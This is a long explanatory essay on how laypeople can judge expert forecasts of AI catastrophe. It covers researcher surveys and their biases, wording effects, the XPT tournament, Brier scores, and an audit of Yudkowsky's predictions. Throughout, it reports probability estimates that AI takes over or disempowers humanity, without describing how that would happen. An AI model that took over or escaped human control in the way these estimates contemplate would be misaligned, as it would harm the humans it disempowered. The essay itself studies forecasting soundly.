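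The median doubled between the two rounds, from 5% to 10%, but this too sounds more dramatic than it is. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median is usually either 5% or 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that in 2023 between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024 the share was 51% for three wordings combined. Once the share passes one half, the median becomes 10%, even if only a few percent of respondents have changed their minds.

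Neither average shows how far apart the researchers are. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey. He doesn't name the survey, but the date and the median match. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more. Portfolio's own figure, 26% of researchers at 25% or above, is consistent with this. So "experts say 10%" covers a group in which half gave answers at or beyond those two figures.

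Of the researchers surveyed, 72% wanted more work on AI safety and 83% thought that AI-made false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, so Hanania goes too far in concluding that the field "can't agree on anything". The researchers disagree much more about the size of the largest risk than about whether someone should study it.

### The nine in ten who did not reply

The team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

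The survey did not reach some relevant experts. The leading AI companies publish less and less at those six venues, so Grace's team thinks the sample contains too few of their researchers. A list of AI authors also includes very few of the biologists, security engineers and political scientists who know how AI could cause harm and how society could respond.

It is harder to account for researchers who were invited but didn't respond. Only about one in ten responded, and about half of those gave a chance of 10% or more. The true share among all invited researchers could be anywhere from about 5%, if every nonrespondent would have given less than 10%, to about 95%, if every nonrespondent would have given 10% or more. Inviting more people wouldn't narrow this range unless a larger share of them responded.

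Neither extreme is believable, so suppose instead that researchers who would say 10% or more are twice as likely to reply as the rest. The respondents split 51 to 49, which is odds of 1.04 to 1. Halving those odds gives 0.52 to 1, so 34% of all invited researchers would say 10% or more. If the worried researchers were five times as likely to reply, the figure would be 17%.

Critics have some reason to suspect a bias of this kind. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, point out that an organisation with a focus on existential risk runs the series. Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably keener to take part. A handful of them even wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But she argues that they cannot explain the result, and most of her evidence comes from the 2023 round:

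- The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". It went to every author whose address the team could find, and respondents were offered about $50, which should attract people who have no cause to promote.
- Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If questions about extinction drove sceptics away, more of them should have quit on the way.
- Only 10.3% said that they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Nearly all safety researchers would presumably choose that answer, so they can't make up much more than a tenth of the sample.
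- Researchers who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample.

The last point is the most persuasive. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about superhuman machines is unlikely to have filled in a questionnaire to warn the world about them. But it also means that part of the headline figure comes from people who were considering the question almost for the first time, which weakens the survey in a different way. This is consistent with Field's finding that few machine-learning researchers know the arguments.

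Grace also measured some smaller biases, which partly offset each other. Women replied about two thirds as often as the average researcher and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but those who did reply gave higher estimates of the risk. In 2024 the team asked non-respondents why they had declined. Only 12 answered, and two of them said they didn't want to contribute to consequences they expected from such research, including more attention to long-term risks. Twelve answers are far too few to show how common this motive is.

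Expert surveys may include too many people who are hopeful about what the field can achieve, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods. This optimistic bias is plausible, since people rarely spend a career on a technology they expect to fail or do great harm.

Together, these checks make it very unlikely that a small group of activists produced the 2023 median of 5%. They give less assurance about the 2024 median of 10%, because the response rate had fallen from 15% to 10%.

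### How wording moves the answers

Grace's team asked some researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the two dates should be close. In the 2024 round, the researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2042 for tasks and by 2098 for occupations.

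The gap was even wider in 2023, when the forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they mention some differences between the questions that might matter. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without a major disruption. The researchers who answered about occupations first predicted when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well choose a later date for the automation of all occupations.

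Estimates also depend on the form of the answer. Half of the researchers received a probability, such as 50%, and estimated how many years it would take before the chance was that high. The other half received a number of years and estimated the probability. In 2023, the researchers who estimated years expected an even chance of machines beating people at every task within 17 years. For those who estimated probabilities, the figure was 34 years.

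Even the headline year, 2042, depends on the analysts' choices. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, average all the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. The result is calculated from the researchers' answers and is not a date that half of them wrote down. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging call for judgement.

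The extinction question had three versions, and each researcher saw one at random. The general version set no time limit and named no cause. Another asked only about catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI, and the third only about the next 100 years. The general version covers both narrower outcomes, so neither can be more likely than the general one. In 2023, however, the median answer was 10% for one of the narrower versions and 5% for the general one. Different people answered each version, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many researchers' estimates are not firm.

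Grace puts more weight on the fact that every version produced a median of 5% or 10%. That is fair for these versions, but a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues showed that a much larger change is possible. They gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

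AI Impacts gives several reasons not to apply this result to its respondents. As far as Grace knows, nobody has repeated the experiment. A researcher who believed the chance was tiny but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. And if the usual figures were a slip that careful thought would correct, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should have given much lower answers, but they gave similar or somewhat higher ones. These are good replies to the claim that 5% really means one in a million, but they don't show that 5% is right. Neither question format is neutral, since mentioning lightning prompts very small numbers and asking for a percentage prompts numbers between 1 and 100.

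Some critics think the survey question shouldn't ask for a probability at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that framing questions this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are and how much their concerns vary.

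In response to the first complaint, Grace says that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. In response to the second, she says that governments bet on guesses about the future whenever they regulate a technology or decide not to. She thinks hearing the guesses of many fairly well-informed people is better than relying on the unspoken guess of whoever makes the decision. Still, she wants readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates, and her team's paper describes the respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Both sides doubt that researchers can predict the future well, but they disagree about whether a poor prediction is worth collecting.

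### Five surveys that seem to disagree

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) chose an open question for their own survey in the summer of 2024. They wrote to 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, while the replies they analysed come to about 4% of the invitations. The same data had already appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), so both publications report a single survey.

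*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how the group responded. The experts rated 24 risks, assuming business as usual. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* credits the study to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which organised the eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worried specialists, also runs a standing panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026 it asked the panel about large disasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

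Leading figures in the AI safety community filled in a questionnaire in February 2026, before a summit on existential risk. The results cover the 59 people who agreed to make their answers public.

| Who answered | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,580 authors from six AI conferences and journals | December 2024 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no time limit in the general version | Median 10%, mean 18% |
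| Standing panel of AI experts | May–June 2026 | Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 59 leading figures in AI safety | February 2026 | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 272 AI experts in a Delphi study | Late 2025 | Chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 from each of 24 risks, for example more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
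| 3,718 authors of AI papers who answered the open question | June–July 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |

The question in the last row allowed only one worry, so the answers may not conflict with the first row, even though the contrast looks the sharpest in the table. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answers in its subtitle that the survey "suggests not". But people can take a risk seriously without ranking it first. Few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, yet most insure against it. Similarly, a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance can be more troubled by fake videos, which already exist.

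The two surveys rank the worries in much the same way, and their results could both be true of the same people. In UCL's survey, malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) came well ahead of existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI. In the December 2024 survey, 83% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

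FRI asked its panel about deaths. Its question covers a mass-casualty catastrophe that leaves the survivors in charge, which Grace's question excludes, but does not cover a takeover that kills hardly anyone. The panel's 2% and the researchers' 10% are therefore estimates of different outcomes.

The panel's other answers depended heavily on how severe an event the question described. The median estimate was a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year, the medians were 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress.

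The Delphi study's bar is also fairly low. By the comparison that Carlsmith used, $100 billion is less than the cost of one Hurricane Katrina. NDTV turned the results into a single 10% chance that AI causes catastrophic harm within five years. The experts in fact put each of 18 risks above 10%, so the chance that at least one of them leads to a catastrophe must also be above 10%, and could be far higher. If the 18 were unrelated and each stood at exactly 10%, it would be

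1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

The categories are clearly related, since one cyberattack could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so 85% isn't the experts' estimate either. Nobody can work out the total from the published figure.

Only the safety leaders answered almost the same question as Grace's respondents, and they gave a much higher figure even though their question covered only the years up to 2100. Here the difference does come mainly from who was asked, because people who attend a summit on existential risk are mostly worried already. Self-selection can have a strong effect. People who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% for the researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists other possible reasons for the gap, including a slightly different question and two years of progress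 in AI.

### A forecast mistaken for a probability

The panel's 2% and 10% figures each assume a particular pace of progress, so neither is its estimate of the overall risk. An overall estimate also requires a probability for rapid progress. The panel's first report seemed to provide one when it said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance by 2030.

FRI had actually asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would say, by 2030, that the state of AI was closest to the rapid scenario. The scenarios are described too loosely to measure which one came true, so it made sense to ask about votes, which can be counted. The mistake was to present a predicted share of votes as the probability of the scenario.

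Two experts could both answer 23% when asked what share of a panel will say that progress was rapid, yet disagree about how likely rapid progress is. One might think there is a 23% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, in which case every panelist will say so, and that otherwise none will. The other might be sure that progress will be slower, but expect 23% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid.

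The prediction does limit the probability that at least half of the panel votes for the rapid scenario. Suppose that *p* is this probability and that 23% is an expert's average over all the outcomes they consider possible. The outcomes in which at least half of the panel votes for the scenario contribute at least *p* × 0.5 to that average, so *p* × 0.5 cannot exceed 0.23, and *p* cannot exceed 46%. A range of 0 to 46% is too wide to combine with the panel's risk estimates.

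Readers, including a blogger who writes as titotal, noticed the problem, and the institute corrected the report. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (LEAP is the panel's name) quotes the new wording, in which the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The error concerned the pace of AI progress, and the 2026 answers about deaths came from separate questions. But forecasting specialists made the error, and a layperson could have found it only by comparing the summary with the question.

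### Widespread concern and no consensus

Surveys show that concern about AI catastrophe is not a fringe view among AI researchers. Even if worried researchers had been five times as likely as others to answer the December 2024 survey, about one in six of all those invited would put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more.

A smaller, newer poll points the same way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews, a news site, asked 103 researchers in early October 2026 whether an AI able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not plausible at all. With so few respondents, chance alone could move the 30% by about nine points either way. A person can also call something plausible while thinking it improbable.

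Experts also have no consensus for a layperson to adopt. In 2024, Grace's team asked researchers what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current pace. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found an even wider split when it asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80%, while others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak.

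A third group in the Nordic poll said that too little is known to make any estimate. A questionnaire that asks for a percentage has no place for this answer, so someone who holds that view must skip the question or enter a number they don't believe in. Nearly all of Grace's respondents entered a number, so her results don't show whether a researcher who answered 10% had weighed the arguments or was only filling in the box.

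No survey can establish how large the risk is. A larger sample measures the average opinion more precisely, but if most researchers share a mistake, surveying more of them won't correct it. Their opinions are evidence about the risk only to the extent that people with their knowledge can foresee such things, and the most direct way to test that is to check their past predictions.

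## Checking experts' track records

Laypeople can check a prediction without understanding how anyone arrived at it, as long as they can see what happened. If someone said in 2022 that no AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2030, a newspaper from July 2025 is enough to show that they were wrong. Laypeople need more help from specialists to use Goldman's other cues. Huang writes in *Track Records* that philosophers often assume past accuracy is the gold standard for identifying experts.

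Useful records on AI risk are scarce, partly because many claims are too vague to check. LeCun's view that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence has no deadline, and people disagree about what "human-level" means. Speakers also choose which predictions to bring up later. Someone who makes 20 predictions, each with a 20% chance of coming true, will get about four right, and can look very accurate by mentioning only those four. Selection can also make experts look worse than they are. Huang points out that a top scientist may work only on extremely difficult questions, or may share their most controversial opinions because the public finds the others dull.

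Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, so a layperson can at most check experts' forecasts of smaller events and judge how relevant their accuracy is to predicting extinction.

### Scoring a forecaster

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. A single forecast isn't enough to check this, since an event with a 20% chance sometimes happens.

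Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same ten events, and five of them happen. Ana gives 50% to all ten. Ben gives 80% to five of them, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben has told us much more about which events would happen.

The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, captures the difference. It counts an event that happened as 1 and an event that did not as 0:

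Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower is better. (Huang subtracts the result from 1, so in her version higher is better.) Ana is off by 0.5 every time, which gives her 0.25. Ben is off by 0.2 on eight events and by 0.8 on two, so his score is

(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16

Confident mistakes carry a heavy penalty. Someone who gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81, more than three times what Ana scores for giving 50%.

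### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to collect scorable forecasts about existential risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though some accounts reverse the two numbers. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other dangers to humanity.

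In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who is FRI's research director, describes the four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, writing more than five million words.

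Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, most of the tournament's prize money was awarded in three other ways. Participants could earn it by writing arguments that persuaded others, by forecasting smaller events that might lead to a disaster, such as a limited nuclear exchange, or by guessing what other participants would answer. The last method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think hard about a question even when its answer will come too late for them to be paid for getting it right.

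The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Few participants changed their minds during months of discussion.

The experts did not give high numbers to every danger, as they might have if they handled small probabilities badly. They put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid, at 0.004%, and the superforecasters' estimate was almost the same. Past asteroid impacts can be counted in the geological record. The two groups disagreed about dangers with no such record, where Karger admits that nobody yet knows how best to ask for small probabilities. Most research on forecasting concerns events whose true chance is between 20% and 80%.

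The tournament's experts were also an unusual sample. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion below it, 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who worried more about AI than most of the others, met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

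Waiting until 2100 would hardly settle whether the superforecasters or the experts were right. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If it does, that outcome will favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1, because they gave it a 99.62% chance and the experts gave it 97%.

### What happened to the short-range forecasts

The tournament also included dozens of questions about the near future, and 38 had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on questions in the experts' own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members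 of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, the individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that always predicts the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

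The overall tie hides a clear difference on AI. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more:

| What AI systems achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
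| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

On climate technology the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did. They were closer to the truth about AI and further from it about climate, so part of their success on AI may come from a general expectation that new technology arrives quickly. (The two sets of experts were presumably different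 people, which makes this only a suspicion.)

### How much four surprises should count

Suppose a layperson starts out thinking the experts and the superforecasters are equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress. When something happens, the odds shift towards the group that gave it the higher probability, by the ratio of the two probabilities. The experts gave a typical AI result in the table a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters gave it about 10%, so it moves the odds from even to 2.5 to 1 in the experts' favour. The layperson should then be about 71% confident that the experts have the better picture.

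If the four results were independent, the layperson could multiply the ratios:

2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 39

At 39 to 1, the layperson would be more than 97% confident. The four actual ratios multiply to about 65, which looks stronger still.

The results are not independent, though. They all measure what the same generation of AI models can do, and scores probably rose together largely because companies spent far more on training than people had expected. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. Astral Codex Ten noted that by 2023 a leak had already put the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at $63 million.

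Both groups might see only two possible futures, a fast one in which all four results happen and a slow one in which none does. If the experts give the fast future 25% and the superforecasters give it 10%, those are also their probabilities that all four results happen, and the ratio is still 2.5. Anyone who sees the first result knows which future they are in, so the other three add no information.

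Real futures are less clear-cut. Suppose each result has a 90% chance in the fast future and a 5% chance in the slow one, while the experts still give each result a 25% chance overall and the other group gives it 10%. All four results together then favour the experts by 4 to 1. A ratio between about 2.5 and 4 therefore seems reasonable, but 39 or 65 seems too high. A layperson should lean towards the experts on the speed of AI progress, by about as much as one or two good predictions would justify.

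Experts may still be underestimating AI progress. METR tests models on software tasks, timing how long each task takes human experts and finding the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the institute began surveying its standing panel on April 20. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four fifths of the rise that the median expert had predicted for the rest of the year had come within 18 days. The forecast could still turn out right, but only if progress almost stopped for the next seven months.

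The superforecasters on this panel no longer predict slower progress than the experts. Their median date for models that complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time is 2028, while the experts' is 2030. The superforecasters may have learned from the earlier surprises. Someone who learned from the 2022 tournament that superforecasters underestimate AI progress more than experts do could therefore adjust forecasts in the wrong direction in 2026.

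### From capability to danger

Knowing who predicted test scores better helps us weigh opinions on AI risk only if the same skill or understanding of AI also makes people better at judging danger.

People who turn out to have misjudged how fast AI improves have some reason to revisit a low estimate of risk that relied on that judgment, because a mistake about capability affects every later part of the risk question. McCluskey found that many superforecasters took recent progress for the kind of hype that had disappointed people before. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would get. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 to 3%.

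The case against starts from a question FRI asked the superforecasters after the tournament. When asked to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace people at most kinds of work, exists by 2070, they raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.38% to 1%. So even if they had been completely wrong about capability and corrected the mistake, their estimate would still have been a third of the experts' 3%, and the experts' figure would presumably rise too on the same assumption. The two groups were also fairly close on when advanced AI would arrive, with medians of 2046 for experts and 2060 for superforecasters. They disagreed mostly about what would happen afterwards.

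The superforecasters in FRI's adversarial collaboration had eight weeks to think about AI risk and still gave very low estimates of it. This weakens the objection that the 1% means little because people who have never taken such AI seriously can't revise their whole view of the future in the time it takes to answer a survey question. The objection may still be true of some respondents.

The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' risk estimates. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and the institute concluded that short-range accuracy so far provides "limited evidence" about whose long-range estimates to believe.

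This test was too weak to rule out a link. It had only 38 questions, and the participants were closely matched in skill. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, and people who generally expect little change do well on those. The worried and the unworried disagree about whether to expect little change from AI, and a few quiet years can't settle that because they don't show who would better foresee a large change.

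In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The pattern also fits a more innocent explanation. The worried participants expect the danger to come from systems much more capable than those of the next few years, so if they are right, their short-range forecasts should look ordinary. Either way, short-range questions are poorly suited to telling these participants apart from the rest.

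The participants who were best at guessing other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. FRI is testing whether people with this skill also forecast the distant future more reliably. They may, but the skill is in understanding other forecasters, who could all be wrong about AI.

Other forecasters with good records are much more worried. One example is Samotsvety, a small group that has done very well in forecasting competitions. According to the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, thirteen of its forecasters put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe comes first. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity at 2.13%. These are different outcomes, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A layperson who wants to follow the best forecasters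 therefore still has to choose between conflicting estimates.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a book on the dangers of superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1. Evidence for people who expect dramatic change tends to come in rare, large pieces like this, while evidence against them builds up slowly.

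### Auditing one person

Public debate is mostly between people who never entered a forecasting tournament, so a layperson has to piece together their records from old essays and interviews. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, tried this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI co-founder who did as much as anyone to develop the argument that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky had begun to write as though that outcome was almost certain. Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other intelligent people who have thought about AI risk for a long time.

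Two of Garfinkel's examples are predictions that clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet to arrive by 2010 at the latest. In 2001, he thought his small team would build superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

A third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, an economist who doubts that AI will take over suddenly. Yudkowsky imagined a small team using a few deep insights and little computing power to write an AI that could improve itself and transform the world very quickly. AI progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky was probably wrong, but he doesn't treat the question as settled. Most of Garfinkel's remaining examples are arguments he thinks Yudkowsky trusted too much, and readers can count those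 as mistakes only if they accept Garfinkel's criticisms.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained that he had chosen the examples that came to mind, because he thought newcomers knew Yudkowsky's successes and not his failures. He admitted that he had not done enough to defend his conclusion about how far to defer, and said he might drop one example after readers offered a kinder interpretation of it. But he still claimed that the list shows a tendency towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He answered the objection that everyone writes foolish things when young by saying that few people start an organisation based on them, and that the nanotechnology prediction closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes about AI now.

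The list can show that Yudkowsky has been badly wrong, but not how often, because nobody counted the predictions that came true. He has had at least one success since. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records their early 2022 forecasts of whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. An AI reached gold in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by at least 2 to 1. Yudkowsky also did better than the tournament's experts, who gave 8.6%, and its superforecasters, who gave 2.3%. This is only one question, however, and it was about capability.

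Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the whole approach of auditing track records. He argued that in a new and difficult field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that people with clean records have mostly never made a bold claim. He added that such audits favour people who publish a view that takes others' opinions into account over people who publish their own impression. Drawing on others' opinions makes a view more accurate, but a person's own impression may give others something new to think about.

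Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker, but said that whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight is a separate question. The first person to take a theory seriously may be too attached to it to judge it well. Another commenter showed why the number can matter. Preventing extinction from an engineered pandemic does good in only one future out of 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, but in half of them if the chance is 50%. Ngo's reply gives a layperson a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but much less reason to adopt his 99%.

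A fair audit would choose the material before anyone looked at the results, such as every interview an expert gave over a certain five-year period. The auditor would record each prediction that a stranger could check, with its date and probability, and find out what others were predicting at the time. A correct prediction shows little if everyone else made it too. A prediction made for good reasons can also fail, so the auditor should assess the reasons as well as the result. The auditor should then do the same for an expert on the other side.

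Hanson is the natural choice, since he was on the other side in 2008. He argued that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data, which has held up well. But he also praised Cyc, a project to build intelligence by entering common-sense knowledge into a computer, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end. Hanson's record in that debate is mixed too, and Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky was more reasonable on some other points. Garfinkel was working from old notes on a debate that fills 741 pages, so we can't work out Hanson's success rate from these examples, or Yudkowsky's from the first list.

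LeCun's record is harder to check because his main claims have no deadline. An auditor would need to collect his predictions that language models would be unable to do particular things, and check all of them, including those that still hold. If many had failed, his forecasts about capability would deserve less weight. The failures would be only weak evidence against his claim that engineers can build guardrails into future systems, just as a correct forecast about a mathematics competition is only weak evidence that AI will kill everyone.

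Even perfect information about experts' track records can mislead people if too many rely on it. Huang built a computer model of scientists who estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round, and everyone can see how accurate everyone else's predictions have been. In one version the scientists form their beliefs only from their own tosses, while in the other they also partly adopt the opinions of those with the best records. The scientists in the second version ended up less accurate, and the most trusted were less reliably the most accurate, because the community settled too early on the opinions of a few. A layperson who asked ten of these scientists would hear much the same answer from each, and could not tell from their records that they had copied it.

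## Checking interests and independence

A scientist in Huang's model who copied a trusted colleague would have given the same answer if the colleague had been wrong. An expert with money or a reputation at stake may also hold the same opinion whether or not it is true. In both cases, the opinion is weaker evidence than it seems. A layperson can check for this without technical knowledge by finding out who pays the expert and where the expert got their ideas.

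### What each group has at stake

Nearly everyone who speaks publicly about AI risk has something to gain or lose, and most groups have interests on both sides:

| Who | What a high estimate of the risk can bring them | What a low estimate can bring them |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | A reputation for powerful products and for candour; rules that smaller rivals can't afford to meet | Fewer rules, faster releases, calmer customers |
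| Company staff with shares | A sense that their work matters, above all in safety teams | A higher share price if nobody slows the company down |
| Safety organisations that depend on donors | Press coverage, donations and influence | Very little, since it removes the main reason to fund them |
| Academics | Grants and attention for work on safety | Grants and attention for other problems; fewer limits on research |
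| Founders of rival approaches | Support for a design that they present as safer | Support for a design that they expect to succeed where today's fails |

An expert's interests often match their opinions without having caused them. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, benefits if people think that AI agents are dangerous. LeCun promotes an alternative to today's language models, so he benefits if people think those models are a dead end and therefore not much to fear. But each man probably chose his project because of what he already believed.

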